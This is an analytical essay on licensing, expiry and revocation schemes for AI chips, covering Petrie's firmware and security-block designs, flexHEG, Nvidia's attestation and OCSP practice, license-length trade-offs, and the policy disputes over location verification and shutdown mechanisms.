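This design depends on three security features the chip must already have. The first is secure boot, which lets the chip run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Without it, the owner could install a version that skips the license check. The second is rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only increase. It stops the owner from reinstalling signed firmware from before the check existed. The third is memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't rewrite. The chip uses it to record which licenses it has used and to store its identity number. Without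 these records, one license could run the chip forever, or run thousands of chips.

Nvidia's product description for the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip also has protected memory, because rollback protection needs somewhere to store the minimum version. He could not tell how much of that memory is free, but guessed tens or hundreds of bits.

That could be a serious limit. If each license used up one bit and the chip had 100 spare bits, each license would have to last about 18 days for the chip to run for five years. With 20 bits, each would have to last three months, and a stolen chip could keep running for that long. Restarts make this worse, because the chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off. A chip that restarted once a week would use up 100 licenses in less than two years.

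Petrie's alternative needs no record of used licenses. At each start, the chip generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs a permission for that request alone, so an old permission will not match a new request. But the chip can't start until it has sent the request to the regulator and received the permission.

### What the firmware design can't stop

An owner who expects the regulator to refuse new licenses can request some early and save them. The exposure window then covers the current license and all the saved ones. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more licenses only after a signed statement from the chip about its own state (attestation) proves that the chip has used the earlier ones.

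A license also doesn't reveal where the chip is. Suppose a trading company buys 1,000 chips with approval and secretly sells 200 abroad. It can keep applying for licenses for all 1,000 and forward 200 of the licenses to the new owner. The regulator will sign them until it learns of the sale, much as a certificate issuer renews a certificate whose key nobody has reported stolen. Petrie notes that smugglers would have to make false applications, and he recommends surprise inspections. Both make smuggling riskier, but the regulator still has to discover the sale before it can refuse a license.

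Chips already in use are another difficulty, because their owners have to install the new firmware. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. Honest owners would probably comply, but someone with smuggled chips has no warranty to lose and can leave the old firmware in place.

### Counting cycles instead of days

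A license could instead have an end date, like a certificate. But the chip would need a trustworthy clock, and its owner would have an obvious reason to set that clock back. A counter inside the chip avoids this because it doesn't depend on the date, so it needs no time server and isn't affected by a flat clock battery. Petrie adds that every AI chip can count its own cycles and that chips probably have several clocks, which they could compare to detect tampering.

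The disadvantage of a counter is that it stops when the chip is idle. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that an operator could secretly leave chips idle to save up usage.

If a company has 10,000 chips, each licensed for 30 days of computing, and the regulator refuses further licenses, the company can leave the chips idle for a year and still run them all for a month. Licenses with an end date would have expired 11 months earlier. A counter therefore limits how much computing the owner can do after a refusal, but not when. That may be enough to make stolen chips unattractive to buyers, but it isn't enough for an agreement that bans a kind of training from a certain day. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports, which would show which chips had been idle.

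### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware design has a single license check, so an attacker who defeats it by physical means can use the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls some minor but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data from one part of the chip to another. It works like this:

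1. The block generates a random nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authority.
3. The authority signs a license for each nonce and returns the licenses.
4. Each block checks its license against a public key built into its circuits and raises its usage allowance.
5. Every operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's results become useless.

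The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on. The nonce prevents the owner from reusing a license, so the block doesn't need to remember old ones. The only key in each block is public, so an attacker has no secret to extract.

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. To free a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, and repeat this for each chip. The design is meant to stop unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. Somebody who frees a handful gains little, because training a leading AI model takes hundreds or thousands of chips working together.

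Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block in each chip, including some that don't rely on public keys or on random numbers, so a flaw in one kind would not unlock the whole chip. But a faulty block could stop a chip whose owner has a valid license.

A stolen signing key would be much harder to handle than a stolen chip. A thief with the authority's private key could sign unlimited licenses, and the authority could not replace the matching public key because it is part of the chip's circuit. The chip's owner could also block any order to distrust the key, so the thief could keep issuing valid licenses for as long as the chips last. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage. If the authority lost its key, every chip that depended on it would stop for good, so the authority needs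 backups in several places.

### Two billion signatures a day

A footnote in the same paper assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses per block per day. Petrie uses these figures to show that a nonce is very unlikely to repeat, but they also show how much work the authority would have:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2 billion signatures a day

Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 23,000 signatures a second, nearly 70 times the rate needed to give 100 million websites a new 160-hour certificate every 80 hours.

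Over five years, the total is 3.65 trillion licenses. The footnote gives 36 trillion, apparently an error by a factor of ten, but this doesn't affect Petrie's conclusion. A nonce has 128 random bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. The chance that a new nonce matches one from any earlier license is about 1 in 10^26.

The authority could reduce the load by issuing licenses less often. One license per block every 30 days would take about 390 signatures a second, but a stolen chip could then run for up to a month. The authority could also sign a single digest of all the nonces from one chip. That would cut the rate to about 23 a second, but each block would need extra circuitry to check that the digest covered its own nonce.

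Steady renewal is also easier than a restart. If a data center with 100,000 chips loses power, their allowances all fall to zero, and the chips need 100 million new licenses in total before they can work again. An authority that could sign 23,000 licenses a second would need about 72 minutes to issue them, even if it stopped serving everyone else.

Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that chips can keep running through a lost connection, with satellite links or even hand-carried storage devices as a backup. If the blocks hold three days' allowance and renew it every 12 hours, they can keep running for at least 60 hours after renewals stop. But they lose this margin when the power fails, so if the power failed during an outage at the authority, the data center could not restart until the authority recovered.

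The signing rate creates a security problem too. A regulator that signs once a month can keep its private key on a machine without a network connection, but one that signs thousands of times a second has to keep the key in constant use on machines that receive outside requests.

Owners of data centers that are disconnected from the internet for security would have a further objection, because about 10 kB of nonces has to leave the building. Petrie accepts that they may worry about secrets leaving with the nonces. With the 2024 firmware design, if the chip has enough protected memory, owners give the regulator the chip numbers once, and after that only licenses need to come in.

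### Licenses that enforce rules and updates

The British research agency ARIA commissioned reports on a more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which would monitor the data going in and out and could block the chip. The authority could then set conditions on how an owner uses a chip as well as decide whether it runs.

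The operating license in this system is a time-limited permission. It could be required for any use of the chip or only for certain tasks, such as very large training runs, and the developer might have to pass an audit to get it. The authority would withdraw permission by not renewing the license.

The rules can also have an end date. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a version in which all the governments that control the rules have to sign each new set, which then lasts about three months. A majority of them can extend the existing set, so that one government can't leave every chip without valid rules by refusing to sign a new one.

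Firmware updates work similarly. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block the chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months. The authority could change this interval as needed.

Petrie and Aarne describe how to combine updates with licenses. Each license states the oldest firmware version the chip may use. If researchers find a flaw in version 7, the manufacturer releases version 8, and the next license requires at least version 8. The guarantee processor stops the chip if its firmware is too old or it has gone too long without a new license. An owner could block a separate order to abandon version 7, but can't block this requirement without also blocking the license the chip needs to keep running. Must-Staple used the same principle for websites.

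The order takes effect only when the owner needs a new license. With three-month licenses, an owner could keep using the flawed version for up to three months. Shorter licenses would reduce the delay but burden operators more. For isolated data centers, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, so that licenses can come in without anything leaking out. Data diodes would not work with the security blocks, which have to send out their nonces.

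### Stopping or slowing down

A chip doesn't have to stop completely when its license expires. According to Ansari, the research organization RAND proposed that an unlicensed chip fall back to 1 percent of its performance. This would leave an honest owner enough computing power to run simple tests while waiting for a renewal. Someone with 10,000 stolen chips would still have roughly the capacity of 100 licensed ones.

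FlexHEG chips could instead revert to a "baseline ruleset" that always permits some uses. It might allow groups of chips too small to train a dangerous model, or models the authorities have already approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights, because it limits how much an authority can take away by refusing a license.

The baseline has to be hard to change, or it would protect nobody, but that also makes its mistakes hard to correct. If somebody finds a way to use the small-group exception for a large training run, the authority can't force owners to install a fix. An approved model may also turn out to be dangerous years later. The 1 percent limit is cruder but easier to get right, since the chip only has to run slowly, whatever the workload.

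### Nvidia's leased software licenses

Nvidia already runs a license system for its commercial software, including the programs that let several virtual machines share one graphics processor. According to its *License System User Guide*, to use the licensed functions, a machine must lease a license over the network from a shared pool when it starts. It renews the lease while it needs it, then returns the license to the pool. If the lease lapses, the machine needs a new one to be entitled to those functions again. The license covers the software, so it doesn't determine whether the processor may run.

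A customer can lease licenses from a server that Nvidia hosts or from one it runs in its own data center. The customer's own server has no connection to Nvidia, and an administrator downloads the licenses and uploads them by hand. Since version 3.4 of the system, the file that sets up this server has been valid for three years. A machine without a network connection can use a license file stored on it.

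Nvidia also lets a customer run up to nine license servers together, so that if the main one fails, another takes over. The guide warns that if one server in a group of two fails, the other becomes a single point of failure.

This shows that leasing permissions to large numbers of machines is practical, even in places without internet access, but it is weak evidence that the method would work against an unwilling owner. Nvidia relies on the customer to run the license server and set its clock correctly, which is reasonable when the customer is paying, wants support and is bound by a contract. An authority could not let a suspected smuggler run the server. Three years would also be a long time for a stolen AI chip to keep working.

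### What exists and what is still on paper

| Design | What limits use | At the limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's firmware license (2024) | clock cycles | chip halts | on paper |
| Petrie's security blocks (2025) | operations | each block stops its part of the chip | on paper |
| flexHEG license | secure clock or cycle counter | chip halts or falls back to baseline rules | on paper, although an early prototype measures power use |
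| Nvidia's software license | a renewable lease | machine needs a new lease for the licensed functions | in commercial use |

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a team could produce a first version of the firmware license in three months and a sturdier one in six, and that in the best case it could reach chips within a year. These were rough guesses made without access to the manufacturers' designs. In April 2026, Ansari still described off switches built into the hardware as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari was more optimistic about licensing that builds on the security features of current chips, judging that it would take engineering work but no fundamental research. However, that assessment doesn't apply to protection against a government with physical access to the chips.

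All the designs for AI chips depend on the chips resisting physical attack, and there is little evidence that they can. Petrie accepts that the firmware version is vulnerable, but argues that attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne use as a comparison the sealed devices that banks and governments use to protect cryptographic keys. None of the four products they found with the highest US security rating had been publicly broken, although an older device from one of the same makers had been. An AI chip gives off far more heat than such a device, which makes it harder to seal. If inspectors can visit regularly, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering may be enough, but a chip in a hidden data center would have to disable itself when someone tampers with it.

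Even a finished design would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that much of the world's computing power would be outside any such system during the transition, but argues that controlling newly made chips is enough because the uncontrolled share shrinks as owners replace old ones. This is more convincing for ordinary companies, which will want faster chips anyway, than for a buyer who expects the authority to refuse a license and would have years to stock up on older chips.

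## Choosing expiry or revocation for each AI chip credential

An AI chip depends on several credentials, and the right way to withdraw trust differs between them. An operating license can reasonably last a week. If the certificate that identifies the chip lasted a week, a chip that had spent a month in a warehouse could no longer prove that it was genuine.

The table compares the license with three other credentials. An attestation result is a signed statement by a checking service that a particular chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, the chip's internal software. The identity certificate, which the manufacturer issues for each chip, contains the chip's public key. The firmware-signing key is the private key the manufacturer uses to sign the firmware.

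| Credential | Who checks it | Who can block news of a withdrawal | How long it has to last | How to withdraw trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating license | the chip | the chip's owner, who may want it to keep running | days or weeks | let it expire |
| Attestation result | a customer about to use the chip | the chip's owner, but the customer then stays away | minutes | let it expire |
| Identity certificate | the checking service | anyone who can cut the service off from the manufacturer | the chip's whole life | revoke it, and reject the chip if its status is missing |
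| Firmware-signing key | the chip, whenever it starts | the chip's owner | the chip's whole life | revoke it, in a message that the chip needs for another reason |

The choice is simplest for the license. Expiry works better than revocation because the owner can block a stop order, and it has little downside because nobody needs an old license once a new one has arrived. Petrie and colleagues also describe chips that stop if they can't confirm that they are near a trusted landmark, such as a server at a known address. This works like a very short license, because the chip stops if no message arrives.

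### The result of an attestation check

Suppose bank.example rents eight Nvidia B200 chips from a cloud company to run an AI model on its customers' records. The chips offer confidential computing, a mode that protects the data from the cloud company. Before the bank sends any records, it wants evidence that the chips are what the cloud company claims:

1. The bank's software sends the chips a nonce.
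2. Each chip signs a report on its firmware and driver, the software that operates it. The report includes the nonce, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. A checking service verifies the signature and the chip's certificates, and compares the report with reference values that Nvidia publishes.
4. The service signs the result, and the bank's software reads it before releasing the records.

Intel (2026) runs a service that checks a computer's main processor and up to eight Nvidia chips in a single request. It forwards the chips' reports to Nvidia's checking service and includes Nvidia's answer in its result. The sample result in its documentation is valid for 300 seconds.

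A result that expires that quickly doesn't need a way to be revoked. The cloud company could block the check, but the bank would then withhold its records. Like a browser that enforces Must-Staple, the bank requires recent evidence and treats its absence as a failed check.

A result describes the chip only at the time of the check. If the bank starts a week-long job, the five-minute limit does nothing for the rest of that week unless the bank's software repeats the check.

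### How Nvidia checks identity certificates

In Intel's sample, the chip's identity certificate expires on 31 December 9999, the conventional date for a certificate with no planned end. This suits a credential that has to work for as long as the chip does. Some Chromecasts failed in 2025 because their manufacturer had chosen an expiry date ten years ahead and hadn't prepared for it. But if a certificate has no real end date, the only way to withdraw trust is to revoke it, for example after somebody has extracted the chip's private key or stolen the chip.

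Nvidia does this with OCSP, which much of the web has stopped using. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, its OCSP service opened in July 2023 with the H100 and began covering the switches that link its chips in August 2024. The service also reports the status of the certificates used to verify Nvidia's drivers and firmware.

By default, the checking software requires a "good" status and a response containing the nonce from its own request (Nvidia's *Evidence Policy*). Nvidia's service returns an error code and an empty result if the status is "revoked" or "unknown", or if it can't reach the OCSP responder (Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*). Intel's service also returns no result if Nvidia's is unavailable, and Intel warns that the nonce may expire during a long delay.

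This is hard-fail, which browser makers rejected. Most of their objections don't apply here. A data center has no hotel login page to get past, and the administrator who sees the error is less likely than a shopper to click through it. But Nvidia's responder is still a single point of failure. If it failed for a day, customers everywhere who insisted on attestation couldn't start new confidential jobs.

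Running the checking software locally only partly removes this dependence. Intel's local version still needs Nvidia's reference values and OCSP responses, so the check times out on a network with no outside connection. For such sites, Nvidia offers an on-premises product that stores both, but Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says customers need an agreement with the company to get it.

Stored responses can delay the effect of revocation. The sample response in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, which concerns a driver or firmware certificate, is valid for 24 hours. If responses about chips last as long, a revoked chip could pass a check against a stored copy for up to a day. A stored response also can't contain a new nonce, so Nvidia lets customers turn off the nonce check. In that case, it strongly recommends contacting the responder over https.

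A day's delay is acceptable for most purposes. The responder's own certificate seems a greater weakness. The one printed in Nvidia's documentation, for the responder that covers the H100's driver and firmware certificates, is valid from 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026 and has a marker telling clients not to check whether it has been revoked. Until it expires, someone who stole the matching key could sign "good" responses for revoked drivers and firmware, though not for revoked chips. The 2026 OCSP standard advises issuers to keep such certificates fairly short-lived.

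Nvidia also marks the certificates for early-access drivers and firmware as "on hold", a kind of revocation that the issuer can later lift and that the web's rules forbid. Customers who want to test such software can set the checker to allow it, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* says the result then contains a warning.

### Revoked chips keep computing

Nvidia's guide recommends that customers stop using a chip whose certificate has been revoked and get a replacement, but the check doesn't force them to. In confidential mode, a chip accepts no work until it is set to "Ready", but Nvidia leaves that step to the user or the software that manages the machines. Outside confidential mode, the step isn't required.

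A smuggler can therefore leave confidential mode off and use the chip as before. Revoking the chip's identity certificate would cut the smuggler off from customers who demand attestation before handing over data or a valuable model. That could hurt a cloud company that rents out diverted chips, but it would not affect a laboratory that trains its own models on them.

Revocation could have more effect if the authority that issues operating licenses required attestation before each renewal. The authority wants to know when a chip's certificate has been revoked, and it would then refuse to renew the license. The chip would stop when its current license ran out. With seven-day licenses and status information up to a day old, a chip would run for at most eight days after the revocation, even if its owner blocked every message.

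### The key that signs firmware

A chip checks the signature on its firmware each time it starts, possibly ten years after the manufacturer made it. As with PC firmware, enforcing an expiry date could stop a working machine from starting, so the manufacturer has to rely on revocation.

The right form of revocation depends on what went wrong. Rollback protection can block a flawed firmware version, but it fails if somebody steals the signing key, because the thief can sign malicious firmware and give it any version number. The chip then has to stop accepting that key. A manufacturer can prepare by building in several public keys and a way to disable each one permanently, so that an update signed with one key can retire another.

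The owner can block that update like any other message. The proposal to put a minimum firmware version in each operating license avoids this problem for flawed versions, and a license could list disabled keys in the same way. But if the license check exists only in firmware, a thief with the firmware-signing key can sign a version that omits it. A short license gives no protection once the owner has installed that version. Checks built into the chip's circuits, such as Petrie's security blocks, don't have this weakness.

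Nvidia can also withdraw trust in a firmware version without accessing the chip, by revoking the certificate that comes with that version's reference values. Chips running that version then fail attestation, and Nvidia's guide tells customers to switch to another version.

These reference certificates do expire. In Intel's sample, the firmware certificate expires on 17 October 2027 and the driver certificate on 8 December 2027. Nvidia's service returns an error for expired certificates, so a chip could fail attestation the day after expiry even though nothing on it had changed. Firefox add-ons failed in a similar way in 2019, but this failure should be easier to fix because Nvidia can publish the same values under a new certificate in one place.

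### Seven days or ninety

How long a license should last depends on how much computing a diverted chip can do after a refusal, and on how long lawful users can cope without the authority. Suppose that licenses have an end date, that owners can't save up spare ones, and that each chip renews halfway through. At any moment, a chip then has between half and all of its license left, or three quarters on average. The authority discovers that a buyer has diverted 10,000 chips and refuses to renew them:

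| | 7-day license | 90-day license |
|---|---|---|
| Time a diverted chip keeps running | 3.5 to 7 days | 45 to 90 days |
| Average | 5.25 days | 67.5 days |
| Total for 10,000 chips | 52,500 chip-days | 675,000 chip-days |
| Outage at the authority before the first lawful chips stop | 3.5 days | 45 days |
| Outage before the last lawful chips stop | 7 days | 90 days |
| Renewals a day for a million chips | about 286,000 | about 22,000 |

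The outage figures assume that renewals are spread evenly. A five-day outage would then stop about 43 percent of chips with seven-day licenses and none with 90-day licenses. If a data center renewed all its seven-day licenses at the same moment, an outage that began just before then would stop all its chips after 3.5 days.

To see what the chip-days are worth, take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100, and assume that a training run uses a third of that speed:

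10^15 × 1/3 × 86,400 ≈ 2.9 × 10^19 operations per chip-day

After the refusal, the diverted chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations with 90-day licenses, or 1.5 × 10^24 with seven-day licenses. According to Ansari, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The 90-day licenses would therefore leave enough operations to train one such model, if the buyer could use the chips well while their licenses expired one after another. The seven-day licenses would leave less than a sixth of the operations needed.

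With a license of about 46 days, 10,000 diverted chips could just reach the EU's threshold. A 30-day license would keep them below it, at about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, and would let lawful users keep working through a 15-day outage. This supports a license of about a month, but only for diversions of this size. With 100,000 diverted chips, the limit on license length falls to less than five days.

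All these figures count from the day of the refusal. If the authority takes 60 days to learn of the diversion, the chips run for an average of 65 days with the short license and 127 with the long one, so the short license cuts the total to about half rather than a thirteenth. Unless the authority can discover a diversion within weeks, inspections or location checks would probably help more than shortening a license from 30 days to seven.

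### Outages and coercion

With expiring licenses, any long interruption at the licensing authority shuts down chips whose users have done nothing wrong. Apart from accidents, an attacker could disable the signing service, a court could order it to stop, or a government could threaten a shutdown in a trade dispute. A website operator can switch to another certificate issuer, but a chip accepts licenses only from the authority whose public key it contains.

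Having several signers would help with both accidents and coercion, depending on how many of them must agree. Suppose there are five signers, each of them out of service 1 percent of the time, independently of the others:

| Signatures needed | Share of the time when no license is available | Signers an attacker must control to license a stolen chip |
|---|---|---|
| all 5 | 4.9% | 5 |
| any 3 | 0.001% | 3 |
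| any 1 | practically never | 1 |

Requiring all five signers makes wrongful renewals hardest, but it lets any one of them halt every chip. Requiring three of the five is a reasonable compromise, because a wrongful renewal and a wrongful shutdown would each need three signers. Signers that use the same cloud provider could all have an outage at the same time, and signers under one government could all receive the same order. Signers in different countries protect better against coercion, but they may find it harder to agree that a chip has been diverted.

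An outage would do less harm if an expired license slowed the chip down instead of stopping it. RAND's proposed 1 percent of full speed would be too little for a hospital, but a more generous version might allow 10 percent for 30 days after a license expires. The hospital could then keep its most urgent services running through a month-long outage. However, every diverted chip would also get the equivalent of three more days at full speed, which raises the average for a seven-day license from 5.25 to 8.25 days.

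Basic uses that never lapse would protect lawful users better. If the rules always allowed a model that the authorities had approved, the hospital could keep using it at full speed. Companies in the middle of a large training run would still have to stop. The diverted chips would keep the same basic uses, so this approach fits a policy aimed at dangerous training better than one meant to make stolen chips worthless.

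### Power over foreign buyers

Whoever renews the licenses has power over buyers in other countries, and those countries have few alternatives. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate the design and production of advanced chips, and they present this concentration as a reason why hardware controls could work. The same concentration gives foreign buyers reason to worry, since a government could stop hospitals and banks in their countries, as well as AI laboratories, by refusing to renew licenses.

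Petrie and colleagues reply that the design should be open source, so that every government can inspect it, and that several states can share control over the rules. They also propose giving foreign states something the seller can't take back. A company with a leading model could let it run on another state's chips, under terms that give the state permanent private use of the model but no way to copy or alter it.

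These answers depend on an agreement among governments that does not exist yet. Until then, the country that makes the chips would probably control the licenses. O'Gara and colleagues argue that buyers might still gain, because a seller's government that can verify where chips are, and deactivate those that reach a forbidden country, has less reason to ban sales to countries that smugglers route them through. They add that governments would need very high confidence in the technology before relaxing any export controls, and would probably still want other safeguards.

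### An authority that renews too easily

The opposite risk is that the authority keeps renewing licenses it should refuse. If the chip maker issues the licenses, refusing one may lose it a large customer. Certificate issuers have faced milder versions of this conflict. For example, DigiCert postponed revocations after a customer went to court. A chip maker could also refuse licenses for the wrong reasons. O'Gara and colleagues mention that Nvidia's terms of service forbid some uses of its cheaper gaming chips, and that companies could use hardware mechanisms to enforce such terms.

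They would rather give oversight to public bodies, because private developers answer mainly to commercial pressure. But a public authority has its own interests, and may want to help its country's exporters, or to reward a friendly government by overlooking where some of the chips went.

Petrie and colleagues want the use of such discretionary powers to be verifiable. One way to do this is a public log of renewals, like the logs in which issuers record website certificates. It could list chip numbers without naming owners, and anyone who found a chip in the wrong country could check whether the authority was still renewing it.

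A log can expose a lax authority but can't replace it. On the web, browser makers can stop trusting an issuer that breaks the rules, and the issuer's customers move to another one. Nobody can drop the licensing authority this way if its key is built into the chip. This seems to me a stronger objection than the risk of outages, which longer licenses and extra signers can reduce.

### Chips already sold

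Neither expiry nor revocation affects a chip that doesn't check for a license, and it would take years to replace enough of these chips with ones that do. Ansari warns that chip production may become less concentrated over about the same period, which would make it harder to require licenses everywhere.

Attestation already works on installed H100s and later chips, so a government could ask large owners to prove regularly that they still have the chips they bought. O'Gara and colleagues describe such proof as a cheap way for honest owners to show they comply with export controls. An owner who stopped responding would face an inspection, but the chips would keep running.

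### Heim's reservations

Lennart Heim, who has written widely on controlling access to computing power, has also warned against expecting too much of hardware mechanisms. He thinks they share the limits of any control based on computing power. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a limit on chips becomes less useful even if nobody breaks the license check. He stresses that someone who has a chip in their own building can spend years looking for a flaw, and he advises policymakers to start with the specific threat and ask whether something simpler would deal with it.

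Cutting off access is often simpler when chips are rented through the cloud, because the cloud company can do it in minutes without any license in the hardware. Ansari describes a proposal by Heim and a co-author under which cloud companies would measure each customer's chip use and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. Customers could get around this by dividing their work among several companies.

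Ansari also lists better algorithms, training spread over many sites, and objections from governments that don't want foreign control over their hardware among the main threats to controls on computing power. These are good reasons not to rely on licenses alone. They are weaker objections to licensing chips that would otherwise be sold outright to buyers the seller doesn't fully trust, because no cloud company controls those buyers' access to the hardware.

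### What Washington, Nvidia and Beijing want

The best-known American proposal, the Chip Security Act, concerns location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Exporters would have to report chips that were diverted or tampered with. The bill would not require an operating license or a way to shut chips down.

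A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a nonce to sign and timing the answer. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can make it seem closer only by extracting the chip's private key and having a computer near the server answer in its place. If that happened, the authority would have to revoke the chip's identity certificate.

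In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules for China, had a "backdoor". The agency cited American calls for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that a shutdown mechanism in hardware would give hackers and hostile states a single weakness to attack. He did not object to monitoring software that a chip's owner chooses to install. That December, Nvidia said it was preparing an optional monitoring service for data centers, and Reuters reported that the service could show which country a chip was in.

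Reber's argument is strongest against a hidden switch. An openly documented license needs no secret inside the chip, but Petrie accepts that the authority's signing key would be a very valuable target, so the objection still partly applies. An optional service avoids the problem because it leaves the owner in control, which also means it won't find chips whose owners want to hide them.

Verification may let companies sell chips to more countries, but the Chinese inquiry suggests China probably wouldn't be one of them. Beijing objected to a feature that Nvidia said didn't exist, so it would hardly accept an American license that could expire. Another country that might otherwise get no advanced chips has more reason to agree.
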